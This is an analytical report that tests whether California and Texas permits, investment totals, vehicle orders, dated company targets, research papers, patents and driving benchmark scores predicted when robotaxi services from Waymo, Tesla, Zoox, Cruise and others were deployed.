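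The DMV's deployment permit was a weaker indicator of deployment than its name suggests. Four companies held one in November 2026, but only Waymo ran a paid robotaxi service in the state. Mercedes-Benz's permit covers a Level 3 system on freeways in daytime at up to 40 miles per hour. Nuro's allows driverless vehicles in two counties south of San Francisco at 25 to 35 miles per hour, and Nuro already had a deployment permit when it was running small delivery robots.

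### How long each step took

Waymo is one of two companies to have collected all seven permits. It received seven approvals between 2014 and 2023, according to Reuters' *Musk touts California robotaxis but Tesla does nothing to get permits* (2026).

| Date | Agency | What Waymo could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | DMV | Test with a safety driver |
| October 2018 | DMV | Test without a driver |
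| 2019 | CPUC | Carry the public free, with a safety driver |
| By February 2022 | DMV | Offer its vehicles commercially |
| February 2022 | CPUC | Charge for rides with a safety driver |
| 2022 | CPUC | Carry the public free, without a driver |
| August 2023 | CPUC | Charge for rides without a driver |

Waymo took almost nine years to get from its first permit to paid driverless rides in San Francisco, including four years between the first and second permits. But it had already deployed near Phoenix in October 2020, when it held only three of the seven permits. The other four came later, so they could not have predicted Waymo's first service, though they did predict its arrival in California.

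Other companies moved at different speeds. Cruise went from driverless testing to free driverless rides for the public in less than a year and a half. Zoox received the same testing permit in September 2020, according to Automotive Fleet's *Calif. Issues Zoox Permit to Test Driverless Cars without Humans* (2020). It opened in Las Vegas in 2025 and first charged for rides there in August 2026, almost six years after getting the permit. These gaps vary too much to give a usual lead time for the next company.

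Zoox's forecast of its commercial launch was more than five years too early, which shows how little an early permit indicated about timing. In December 2018 Zoox became the first company that the CPUC allowed to carry passengers, with a backup driver and no fares. Connecticut Public (2018) reported that Bert Kaufman, Zoox's head of corporate and regulatory affairs, called this "a really, really significant milestone" and expected the commercial launch toward the end of 2020.

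Zoox also needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards before it could charge passengers, because its vehicle has no steering wheel. Neither Californian agency could grant one. According to Moon (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox is the first steering wheel-free robotaxi to get regulatory approval*, federal regulators granted the exemption in July 2026, and paid rides began in Las Vegas within weeks.

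Late permits like that one give short but dependable notice of a launch, and Waymo's expansion within California is another example. The DMV approved a much larger operating area in 2025. Waymo asked the CPUC for permission to charge fares there on 28 January 2026, and the CPUC approved the request on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). Two months later, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Diego, which was in the new area. An outsider could have expected that launch for most of a year beforehand.

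The same approval would have been a poor predictor of scale. It covers 18 counties with about 25 million residents, but *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo said right away that it would not launch in all of the new areas immediately. Regulators can also restrict what a company may do without changing the number of permits. In late 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after some drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo remained on the list of companies with a deployment permit.

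### Tesla in California and Texas

Tesla reported no autonomous test miles in California in any year from 2020 to 2025, according to Reuters. Its total since 2016 was 562 miles, compared with more than 13 million for Waymo. Tesla held only the entry-level permit and had not applied for another by February 2026. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had told investors in October 2024 that he would be "shocked" if approval did not come the next year.

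The service Tesla calls a robotaxi in the San Francisco Bay Area has an employee in the driver's seat using driver-assistance software. It runs on the kind of permit that limousine companies hold, and Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, has said it is not an autonomous vehicle service. News coverage often missed this distinction. Road to Autonomy pointed to a local headline announcing that Tesla's robotaxis now served San Francisco's airport.

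Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has consulted for the California DMV, told Reuters that "regulators are ready, and they are not", referring to Tesla. He was clearly right about California, where regulators could not delay an application that Tesla had not made. But the lack of an application there did not predict whether Tesla could run driverless cars elsewhere. Tesla began unmonitored rides in Austin when it had reported only 562 autonomous test miles in California, and the service later spread to Florida.

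Tesla did not need a series of permits in Texas. Under a 2017 law, Senate Bill 2205, a company could run a driverless car on public roads without prior approval from a state agency if the car was insured, carried a recording device and could obey traffic laws. Cities could not add their own rules. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, companies that run driverless vehicles commercially have needed authorisation from the Texas DMV since 2026, and the DMV can suspend or revoke it. Companies get it largely by declaring that their vehicles meet the legal conditions, and they don't have to complete a set number of test miles first.

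The Texas authorisations are new public information about who intends to operate there. They came too late to predict Tesla's first driverless rides. Because a company can qualify based mostly on its own statements, they probably won't separate strong systems from weak ones as well as California's driverless testing permit did.

Three of the four American companies with a driverless public service first opened it outside California: Waymo in Arizona, Zoox in Nevada and Tesla in Texas. Cruise started in San Francisco. Companies did much of their testing in California, which had the strictest rules and the best records, but often launched where it was easier. An indicator based on one state can therefore be right about that state and still miss the first launch, and a company's absence from it means little unless the company has to test or launch there.

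### Nevada, China and the size of a licence

Nevada limits how many cars each company may run, so its licences look like forecasts of fleet size. Tesla asked to run up to 5,000 robotaxis around Las Vegas, and in August 2026 it initially got 10, with a top speed of 45 miles per hour (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). A day after that report, the state's transportation commissioners approved all 5,000 for the first year. The limit is 1,000 each for Waymo and for Aviari, a subsidiary of Uber (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, 2026, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*).

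Tesla's licence allowed more cars than Waymo's, although Waymo's driverless fleet was about twenty times the size of Tesla's. The number of cars a licence allows depends mostly on how many the company asked for, and asking for more cars is much cheaper than building and running them.

In China, companies need permission for each city, as Baidu did for Wuhan and Chongqing in 2022. California's lists don't track these permissions. Pony.ai runs public services in several Chinese cities, but California's October 2026 list puts it at the entry level, alongside the chip company Qualcomm. Chinese permits also cover different kinds of system. Volkswagen got a permit in Hefei in 2026, but *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) describes a Level 3 system for cars that Volkswagen wants to start delivering in 2027. A tally of Chinese "autonomous driving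 permits" could easily count such cars together with robotaxis.

### The 50,000-mile rule

Until 2026, California did not require companies to obtain the DMV's permits in order, according to the Assembly committee. The rules adopted on 28 April require them to test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for deployment. A company must drive 50,000 miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV. The committee describes a lower threshold of 10,000 miles for vehicles that travel below 25 miles per hour. Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

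Tesla objected to the minimum mileage while the rules were in draft. Its 562 miles are about 1% of the first threshold. But the requirement is easy to meet for a company that is seriously testing. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish a 50,000-mile stage in 25 days, and Zoox would have needed less than four weeks at its 2023 pace. Companies can also choose easy roads. Reaching 50,000 miles will therefore show that a company is trying to deploy in California, but it will be weak evidence of how well its cars drive.

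Under the rule, test mileage should come before a driverless permit, as building permits come before construction. Tesla Robotaxi LLC was on the DMV's October 2026 list of companies testing with a safety driver. If Tesla wants to run driverless cars in California, its test miles should first rise in the state's new quarterly reports.

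## Investment, vehicle orders and company targets

A small fleet can finish one of California's 50,000-mile stages in a few weeks, but developing a driverless car has cost some companies billions of dollars. People who invest that much have good reason to examine the technology carefully first, so their decisions might be informative. Companies also ordered tens of thousands of vehicles and announced launch dates, which drew press coverage but committed them to very little.

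### Counting the money

No source has a consistent yearly series for investment in self-driving cars from 2015 to 2026. An early estimate, Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017), added up more than 160 publicly announced deals between August 2014 and June 2017 and got nearly $80 billion.

More than half of the nearly $80 billion total in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years* (2017) was Qualcomm's planned $47 billion purchase of NXP, which sold chips for all kinds of cars. Qualcomm abandoned the purchase in July 2018 because Chinese regulators had not approved it. Another $15.3 billion was Intel's purchase of the driver-assistance firm Mobileye. Without these two deals, the total is less than $18 billion.

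Later figures come from commercial databases of private funding rounds. *Q4 2024 Mobility Tech VC Trends* (Geurkink, 2025) gives PitchBook's yearly totals for all mobility technology, which includes scooters, electric cars and ride-hailing. F-Prime's *State of Robotics 2025* (2025) uses PitchBook data for autonomous vehicles alone, but only in the Americas, Europe and Israel. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both use the database Quid. The Crunchbase totals and PitchBook's worldwide figure for 2026 come from Live in the Future's *Three Companies Got 84% of $21.4 Billion in AV Funding* (2026). The S&P Global totals come from Vidal and Gupta (2026). All amounts are in billions of dollars.

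| Year | All mobility, PitchBook | Autonomous, PitchBook | Autonomous, Crunchbase | Autonomous, Quid | Autonomous, S&P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 25.6 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 38.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2017 | 35.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 58.7 | – | – | – | – |
| 2019 | 60.9 | – | – | – | – |
| 2020 | 50.9 | 8.2 | – | 4.5 | – |
| 2021 | 94.0 | 9.7 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 42.6 | 4.1 | – | – | – |
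| 2023 | 26.5 | 2.4 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | 27.2 | 8.4 | 12.1 | – | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 5.9 | 7.9 | 10.2 |
| January to April 2026 | – | nearly 19 | 21.4 | – | 23.3 |

The databases give different totals for the money companies raised in the same year. For 2025, S&P's total is over 70% higher than Crunchbase's. S&P counts makers of components and software, and its 2026 figure includes $1.75 billion for Saronic, which builds unmanned boats. For 2020, Free Writings & Perspectives (2021) gives another figure, $7.3 billion in 105 deals. The Crunchbase column is the least reliable because it comes second-hand from an article with inconsistent figures. The article calls 2021 the previous record year, at under $9 billion, but lists $12.1 billion for 2024.

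The Brookings researchers expected investment in 2018 alone to exceed their $80 billion figure. S&P's data cover a narrower category, private equity investment, which was below $23.3 billion in every full year from 2017 to 2025.

### Did the money come before deployment?

Funding for mobility technology more than doubled between 2015 and 2019, and Waymo deployed in October 2020. The databases behind this apparent leading indicator left out the most important spending, because Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, paid for everything until Waymo first took outside money in March 2020. Outsiders still don't know how much Alphabet spent. The Conversation put Waymo's losses at $4.8 billion in 2020 and $5.2 billion in 2021, but these appear to be losses for the whole group of experimental businesses that Alphabet reports together.

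Investment in autonomous vehicles fell as driverless services began to spread, which made it a misleading indicator of deployment in this period. Funding dropped 75% between 2021 and 2023 in F-Prime's data. During those two years, Cruise and then Waymo began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, and Baidu did the same in Wuhan and Chongqing. In a November 2023 headline, PitchBook reported that funding for mobility technology was heading for a six-year low.

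In October 2022 Bloomberg published a long article on the self-driving industry's failures, quoted in Jalopnik's *$100 Billion And 10 Years Of Development Later*. The Bloomberg article cited a McKinsey estimate that investors had put about $100 billion into self-driving, and described an emerging consensus that robotaxis might still be decades away. By then, Cruise had been charging for driverless rides in San Francisco for four months.

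The drop probably had little to do with self-driving cars. Funding for all mobility technology fell 72% over the same two years, as investors pulled back from start-ups of every kind.

Investment recovered after the services had been shown to work. Waymo's $5.6 billion round in October 2024 made up two-thirds of the investment F-Prime counted that year, and its $16 billion round in February 2026 made up 69% of the investment S&P counted from January to April. Kyle Kreshover, a private equity lawyer, told Vidal and Gupta that Waymo's success in several cities had built public trust and that people could now see "a light at the end of the tunnel".

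Investment rose before the first deployment, fell during the launches that followed, and rose again once Waymo was growing. It could not be used to predict when deployment would happen, and an analyst could conclude that it led or lagged deployment by choosing different years.

### Did the best-funded companies deploy?

Total investment in the industry can't show which companies will succeed, but individual companies' valuations might. To judge investors fairly, the table uses each company's highest valuation known by 2022, before most outcomes were clear.

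Each figure is the highest valuation investors had given the company by then, in billions of dollars, except TuSimple's, which is its value when it listed on the stock market.

| Company | Valuation | Year | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 30 | 2020 | Deployed in 2020 and now has the largest American service |
| Cruise | 30 | 2021 | Deployed in 2022, closed after GM withdrew in 2024 |
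| Aurora | 13 | 2021 | Never ran a robotaxi service, moved to trucks |
| Argo AI | 12 | 2021 | Closed in 2022 without deploying |
| Nuro | 8.6 | 2021 | Had not deployed |
| Pony.ai | 8.5 | 2022 | Deployed in China |
| TuSimple | 8.5 | 2021 | Tested trucks, then left the American market |
| Uber's self-driving unit | 7.3 | 2019 | Uber sold it to Aurora in 2020 |
| Zoox | 3.2 | 2018 | Amazon bought it in 2020, and it deployed in 2025 |

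The two most valuable companies both deployed, but below them the ranking is almost useless for predicting deployment. Pairing each of the four companies that deployed with each of the five that didn't gives 20 pairs. The company that deployed had the higher valuation in 11 pairs and tied in one, while a random ranking would average 10. If we count Cruise as a failure, as many analysts would have after December 2024, the company that deployed had the higher valuation in only 6 of 18 pairs and tied in two, which is worse than chance.

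Zoox had the lowest valuation of the nine. It had raised about $1 billion when Amazon bought it, reportedly for about $1.2 billion, well under half its 2018 valuation. Argo AI had about $3.6 billion from Ford and Volkswagen and never opened a driverless service. Amazon has presumably spent far more on Zoox since buying it, but that spending doesn't appear in any funding database. Tesla and Baidu aren't in the table because they paid for self-driving out of their other businesses.

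Valuations also moved a lot without much change in the technology. Foley & Lardner (2022) listed Aurora's 2021 stock-market merger at $13 billion. By October 2022, Aurora was worth less than $3 billion, according to the Bloomberg article, also quoted in Atrios (2022). Analysts had valued Waymo at $175 billion in 2018, when all its public rides had safety drivers. In 2020, the year Waymo deployed, investors valued it at about $30 billion.

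Investors valued Waymo at $45 billion in 2024, according to Global Venturing (2024), and at $126 billion in February 2026. Sacra's *Booking.com of robotaxi* estimates that Waymo's annualised revenue was then $355 million, so the 2026 valuation was about 355 times revenue and still depended mostly on expectations of future business.

### Vehicle orders

In March 2018, Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACE electric cars, which it said would be enough for a million trips a day. On 31 May, Fiat Chrysler said Waymo would also buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls being excited, because he already believed the technology was close to large-scale commercial use.

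The two orders were for up to 82,000 vehicles, and the words "up to" let Waymo buy as few as it liked. It ran hundreds of the minivans and retired them in 2023. In October 2026 its whole fleet, including vans from the Chinese manufacturer Zeekr, was about 4,000 vehicles, less than 5% of the number it had announced eight years earlier. The orders showed that Waymo intended to run a taxi service, but they were a very poor guide to how large it would be.

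Cruise had similar plans. According to The Conversation, the company had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco in September 2022 and planned to have 5,000. Cruise lost its permits in October 2023.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported in October that Waymo had a new target of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 and would pay for them partly with $5 billion it had just borrowed. Waymo also wanted to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

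This plan is more credible than the orders of 2018. Waymo already runs a large service, and it can probably afford the cars, since $5 billion would cover 16,000 of them at over $300,000 each. There is also a commercial reason for the number of cars. *Here at Last* (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, 2026) estimates that a robotaxi company needs 15,000 to 20,000 vehicles to cover its operating costs.

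But Waymo's schedule is very fast. The consultants found that companies usually add only 250 to 300 cars a year in each city. At 300 a year in each of 15 cities, Waymo would add about 5,000 in fourteen months. To meet its plan, it would have to add cars three times as fast in each city or open in many more places. Its suppliers are also giving round numbers again, with Hyundai planning to build "tens of thousands" of robotaxis for Waymo.

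### Dated targets

Companies have announced many dates for driverless cars. The table compares the best-known ones with what happened.

| Company | Announced | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016 | Mass-produced driverless cars for ride-hailing by 2021 | Never happened |
| Tesla | October 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration by then |
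| GM | November 2017 | Driverless taxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and never reached that scale |
| Tesla | April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First rides without a monitor in January 2026, about 200 cars by September |
| Tesla | October 2024 | Cybercab available before 2027 | First Cybercabs in service in Austin in September 2026 |
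| Tesla | January 2025 | Paid rides in Austin with nobody supervising in the car, by June 2025 | Opened in June with monitors on board, removed the first of them seven months later |
| Tesla | July 2025 | Robotaxis available to about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Austin and the Bay Area only, with staff on board |
| Waymo | 2025 | One million paid rides a week by the end of 2026 | Over half a million in October 2026 |

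Waymo will probably miss its goal. Sacra estimated that Waymo gave about 500,000 paid rides a week in February 2026, and Stumpf still put the figure at "upwards of a half-million" in October. Stumpf's figure may be an old number that journalists keep repeating, since Waymo was growing in California. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September, which was a record but only 13% more than in June.

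Waymo's goal of a million rides a week is consistent with the 8,000 cars it reportedly wanted by the end of the year. Half a million rides a week on 4,000 cars is 125 per car, or about 18 a day, and at that rate a million rides a week would take 8,000 cars. In 2018, Waymo had expected 50 trips a day from each Jaguar.

Companies did better at meeting small, near-term targets. Tesla opened in Austin in the month it had promised, although with monitors, and put the first Cybercabs into service months ahead of its target. No company met a target for a large service on time. Musk's targets were the least accurate, yet Tesla has deployed, while Ford missed its target and ended up with no service. A company's accuracy about dates therefore didn't show whether it would eventually succeed.

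Companies have an incentive to announce ambitious dates because doing so can raise their share price and help them hire engineers, and missing a date does them little harm. Ford and GM were also competing with each other and with Google for attention in 2016 and 2017, when a carmaker without a date looked as though it had fallen behind.

### Money for research and money for operations

A company funds research for the chance that the technology will work one day, but depots, chargers, cleaning staff and hundreds of cars are only useful if the cars can carry passengers soon. A company should therefore spend on operations only when its engineers, who know more than outside investors, think the system is nearly ready.

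Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that some companies spent more than $10 billion on research before their first commercial launch, but that opening in a new American city costs $15 million to $30 million and takes up to two years. Spending on a new city is too small to notice in yearly investment totals, so an outsider would have to look for leases, job advertisements and vehicle deliveries.

The cases partly support the idea. Ford and Volkswagen paid Argo AI mainly to develop technology, and this did not lead to a driverless service. In June 2021, GM's finance arm gave Cruise a $5 billion credit line to buy vehicles, and Cruise opened its driverless rides to the public eight months later. Waymo already had a paid driverless service to expand when it raised $5.6 billion in October 2024. It went from four cities in May 2025 to 15 in September 2026 by Stumpf's count, or 14 by Compton's.

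Cruise is also the best counterexample, because it closed despite having a credit line for vehicles as large as Waymo's new debt. Money for operations was a sign that Cruise believed it was ready to launch, but Cruise could be wrong about how safely it could grow. The 2018 vehicle orders were misleading for a different reason. They looked like spending on operations, but Waymo had not paid for most of the cars.

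Many of the newest commitments have the same weakness. Uber will invest up to $1.25 billion in the carmaker Rivian through 2031 and plans to deploy up to 50,000 robotaxis, according to Vidal and Gupta. It also has a deal with Nuro and the carmaker Lucid for 20,000 more, the first due in 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Uber's funding for Waabi, another self-driving company, depends partly on Waabi meeting performance milestones. Outsiders will learn more from Uber's actual payments and vehicle deliveries than from the announcements.

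## Papers, patents and benchmark scores

A paper or patent application is at least evidence that somebody has done some work, while a company can announce an order for 20,000 cars at almost no cost. Researchers publish dated results, patent offices record who filed what, and academic groups rank driving software on shared tests. All of this is public, so analysts often used it to judge who was ahead.

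### Papers and launch dates

Mora, Wu and Panori (2020), in *Mind the Gap*, searched the database Scopus for publications with terms such as "autonomous vehicle", "driverless car" or "self-driving car" in the title, abstract or keywords, and found 18,153 from 1970 to 2019. Of these, 55% appeared from 2017 to 2019, with 4,841 in 2019 alone. Sadeghpour and Beyazıt (2024), in *Exploring the Landscape of Autonomous Vehicles Research*, searched Web of Science for journal articles only, added terms such as "robotaxi", and found 14,722 up to January 2023. The yearly number first passed 100 in 2012 and rose sharply from about 2014.

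The boom in papers therefore started about six years before Waymo's deployment, eleven years before Zoox opened in Las Vegas and twelve years before Tesla's first unmonitored rides, so it gives no usable lead time. Mora and colleagues studied the boom closely, yet wrote that self-driving vehicles were still far from being commercially available. Their journal accepted the paper on 31 August 2020, 38 days before Waymo opened its service to the public.

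*The Road to Autonomy* (Domenteanu, Diaconu and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly counts for a narrower topic, English-language journal articles on AI in autonomous vehicles.

| Year | Articles | Driverless services |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 | – |
| 2018 | 45 | – |
| 2019 | 103 | A few hundred early riders near Phoenix |
| 2020 | 212 | Waymo opens to the public near Phoenix |
| 2021 | 299 | – |
| 2022 | 433 | Cruise opens in San Francisco, Baidu starts charging in Wuhan and Chongqing |
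| 2023 | 475 | Waymo starts charging in San Francisco, Cruise loses its permits |
| 2024 | 612 | GM stops funding Cruise's robotaxis |

The count more than doubled every year until 2020 and then grew more slowly, so someone watching the growth rate would have seen the field slowing as services opened. Much of the early growth probably had little to do with cars, because deep learning was spreading through every branch of engineering at the time. The same search found 468,323 documents on machine learning in general.

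The totals also depend heavily on the search terms. *The Research on the Autonomous Vehicles* (Liao and Cheng) found only 2,663 papers for 2001 to 2021. The four most prolific authors in that set mainly study warehouses, where "autonomous vehicles" are machines that store and fetch goods. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence Research in Autonomous Vehicles (2015–2025)* (Bulut, 2025) searched for "AV" as well as the full phrase and found 856 papers, with the yearly count rising from one in 2015 to 195 in 2024. Of the seven most cited, one is about robots in the COVID-19 pandemic and another is about AI in manufacturing firms.

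### Who published the most

The United States and China published the most in both Sadeghpour and Beyazıt's count and Bulut's, and they were also the first countries with driverless services. This is weak evidence that publication counts predict deployment, because the two countries publish the most in nearly every field of engineering. Germany, South Korea, England, Canada and Australia came next in Sadeghpour and Beyazıt's ranking. None of them had a driverless public service at the end of 2022, by which time American and Chinese companies were charging for rides.

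Growth in papers predicted deployment no better. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project that tracks research output, counted articles on "autonomy", a topic that may include robots other than cars. Between 2019 and 2024, yearly output grew by 444% in India, 268% in China and only 28% in the United States, where Waymo expanded.

Liao and Cheng put Tsinghua University first with 72 papers, followed by Tongji University (46), the University of Michigan (43) and MIT (40). No Arizona university is on their list of leaders, although the Phoenix area had the first service. The University of Texas at Austin is on it, and Austin now has robotaxis, but Texas's permissive law is a better explanation. The Observatory's company figures are no better a guide to deployment. Bosch published 44 articles, BMW and Baidu 30 each, and Honda 29, but only Baidu has deployed of these four.

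### Patents

Patent applications rose at about the same time as papers. According to the European Patent Office's *Patents and self-driving vehicles* (2018), companies filed 922 applications there in 2011 and 3,998 in 2017. The rankings of patent holders in the table come from Fortune's *Automakers, Not Silicon Valley, Lead in Driverless Car Patents* (2016); Quartz's *Germany’s automotive giants top the charts for autonomous-driving patents*; Gardner Business Media's *Bosch, Toyota Lead Patent Applications for Self-Driving Cars* and *Waymo Surges Ahead in Automated-Driving Patents*; MediaPost's *Waymo Takes Big Lead in Self-Driving Car Patents*; the European Patent Office; and KrASIA's *Ford and Toyota top self-driving technology league table*.

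| Who ranked | Data | Leaders, in order | Google or Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Published January 2016 | Toyota, Bosch, Denso, Hyundai, GM | 26th |
| Cologne Institute | 2010 to 2017 | Bosch, Audi, Continental | In the top ten |
| Grünecker | Since 2010, undated | Bosch, Toyota, Volkswagen, Denso | 26th |
| L.E.K. Consulting | Undated | Waymo, GM, Ford, Honda | 1st |
| Nikkei and Patent Result | 2018 | Waymo, Toyota, GM, Ford, Nissan | 1st |
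| European Patent Office | 2011 to 2017 | Samsung, Intel, Qualcomm, LG | 14th |
| Nikkei and Patent Result | January 2021 | Ford, Toyota, Waymo | 3rd |

Google was either far ahead of everyone in patents or behind 25 other companies, depending on who counted. L.E.K. credited Waymo with 2,118 filings, and Grünecker credited Google with 140. The European Patent Office counted any technology that helps fully automate vehicles, including communications, so phone and chip companies lead its list and Boeing is on it.

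Carmakers and their suppliers mostly led in simple patent counts. Toyota had more than 1,400 patents in the Thomson Reuters ranking, over twice as many as any other company, but a Toyota spokesman told Reuters that a fully self-driving car was a long-term goal. Reddie & Grose's *Japanese Automotive Companies being overtaken in the race for self-driving cars* (2018) cites a study by Japan's patent office, which found that most Japanese applications concerned driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2 rather than full self-driving. Tony Trippe, who led the Thomson Reuters analysis, warned that the number of patents did not necessarily show leadership, and that companies outside the United States tend to file more aggressively.

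Nikkei's 2018 ranking is the best evidence for patents as a leading indicator. The firm Patent Result weighted each patent by how often examiners cited it and how often rivals challenged it, so Waymo's 318 patents outscored Toyota's 682. Waymo deployed two years later. GM, which controlled Cruise, ranked third.

The same method did worse after Waymo launched its service. In January 2021, three months after the launch, it ranked Waymo behind Ford and Toyota. Ford's score had risen by 260%, partly because of its patents on automated parking. State Farm, an insurance company, ranked fifth, and Baidu ranked 23rd. Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022. An analyst who trusted the weighted ranking in 2018 would have been right, but could not have told from the method itself that the ranking was no longer reliable in 2021.

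Tesla is the clearest case of patent counts failing to predict deployment. L.E.K. counted "barely a handful" of Tesla patents, and Computer&Automation's *Autonomous driving* noted that the company had not yet played a role in the patents the Cologne Institute counted.

National totals were also misleading. German companies held 52% of the patents in the Cologne Institute's count, and Hubertus Bardt, its head of research, told Quartz he was optimistic about their prospects. *Deutsche Industrie stark bei Autonomem Fahren* (Bardt, 2019) put the German share at almost 40%, and *Autonome Mobilität und autonome Automobile* (Bardt, Kohlisch et al., 2025) put it at 27% for 2010 to 2021. Chinese applicants filed only 194 of the European Patent Office's applications in 2017, fewer than half as many as Japanese applicants, but China had driverless services first. Companies that planned to operate only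 in China had little reason to file in Europe.

Patent offices also publish applications about 18 months after companies file them, which uses up much of any lead time.

### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a shared test that lets researchers compare systems. KITTI, released in 2012, consists of recordings from a car driven in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Waymo Open Dataset began in 2019 with a similar collection of short scenes from American cities. Researchers use all three mainly to test perception. A common score is average precision, which rises when software finds more of the cars, cyclists and pedestrians that people have labelled and reports fewer that aren't there.

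Planning tests evaluate how well software chooses where the car should go next. In an open-loop test, the software proposes a path for a recorded scene but never controls the car, and researchers compare its path with a reference, often the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the software drives in a simulator, so its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. CARLA is a widely used simulator for closed-loop tests, and nuPlan offers both kinds of test using recorded traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a compromise in which the software drives but the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever it does.

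A car can have high average accuracy on recorded scenes and still be dangerous. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a hundred gets the same score whether that pedestrian was standing on the pavement or stepping into the road. The recordings are also short, and all of nuScenes lasts about five and a half hours, or roughly 110 miles at 20 miles per hour. If a system drove 110 miles without a failure, we could be 95% confident only that it fails less than about once every 37 miles. (With no failures in *n* miles, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.) Waymo was averaging nearly 30,000 miles per disengagement when it deployed.

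### How fast scores rose

Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in CARLA, has 220 short routes built around 44 kinds of difficult situation. For each route, the score is the percentage completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but does both gets 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The driving score is the average over all routes.

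UniAD, a research system from 2023, scores 45.8. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score by May 2026 was 89.2, by SparseDriveV2. The share of routes finished without an infraction rose from 16% to 70%.

This rapid progress came years after Waymo first deployed, so it could not have predicted that service. Even the best system in the comparison failed on more than a quarter of the routes, at a time when Waymo was giving about half a million paid rides a week. The routes are deliberately hard, and Waymo's cars might not get a perfect score either. But none of the 15 systems that Wang and colleagues compared runs a working robotaxi service, so the ranking can't distinguish companies that deployed from those that did not.

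### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Researchers have known for years that open-loop results are a poor guide to driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reports that even the best open-loop measures only loosely predicted closed-loop performance. Wang and colleagues report that the top open-loop entry in the 2023 nuPlan challenge did poorly in closed-loop driving. They also describe a simple network that matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

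*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons for the mismatch. Open-loop tests only cover situations that a competent human driver got into, but a system that drives itself can get into others. The tests may penalise a safe path because the human chose another, and the other road users in them don't respond to the software's actions. Closed-loop results also depend on details of the simulator and on chance.

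Wang and colleagues compared older and newer open-loop measures. For seven systems, they checked whether a smaller average distance between the proposed and human paths went with a higher closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest distance but the second-worst driving score. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a higher score. Recalculating it from the published figures gives −0.14. With so few systems, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

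A newer measure, the PDM score from a benchmark called NAVSIM, did much better:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

The score can fall to zero if the car causes a collision (NC) or leaves the drivable area (DAC). The other terms reward keeping a safe time gap (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Across eight systems, the score's rank correlation with Bench2Drive scores was 0.90.

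The progress score alone had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for the collision score. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so the measure hardly separated them. The most cautious system, SafeDrive, ranked third on the PDM score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where it lost points for going too slowly.

Results for newer AI models are mixed. *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which covers models that process both images and text, reports a correlation with closed-loop driving of 0.66 for basic perception tests and 0.42 for tests of higher-level reasoning. All these closed-loop scores come from simulators, so even a correlation of 0.90 does not show how well the test scores or the closed-loop scores predict driving on real roads.

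### Did research lead deployed systems?

The strongest evidence for research as an indicator comes from particular ideas rather than totals. In end-to-end driving, for example, a single neural network goes from camera images to a driving decision. Tesla moved its customers' driver-assistance software to this approach in early 2024 and started unmonitored rides in Austin two years later. Someone who followed the research would have seen the approach coming.

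But the lead time depends on which paper we count from. Dean Pomerleau described a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images in 1989, Nvidia's engineers published a modern version in 2016, and UniAD came out in 2023. Those papers came 35 years, eight years and one year before Tesla's change. The idea was also unnecessary for the first deployment, since Waymo opened in 2020 with separate components for perception, prediction and planning.

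Companies also choose when to publish. Waymo released its Open Dataset in the summer of 2019, after it had secretly begun driverless rides near Phoenix. Anyone who read only the research would have underestimated the company's progress.

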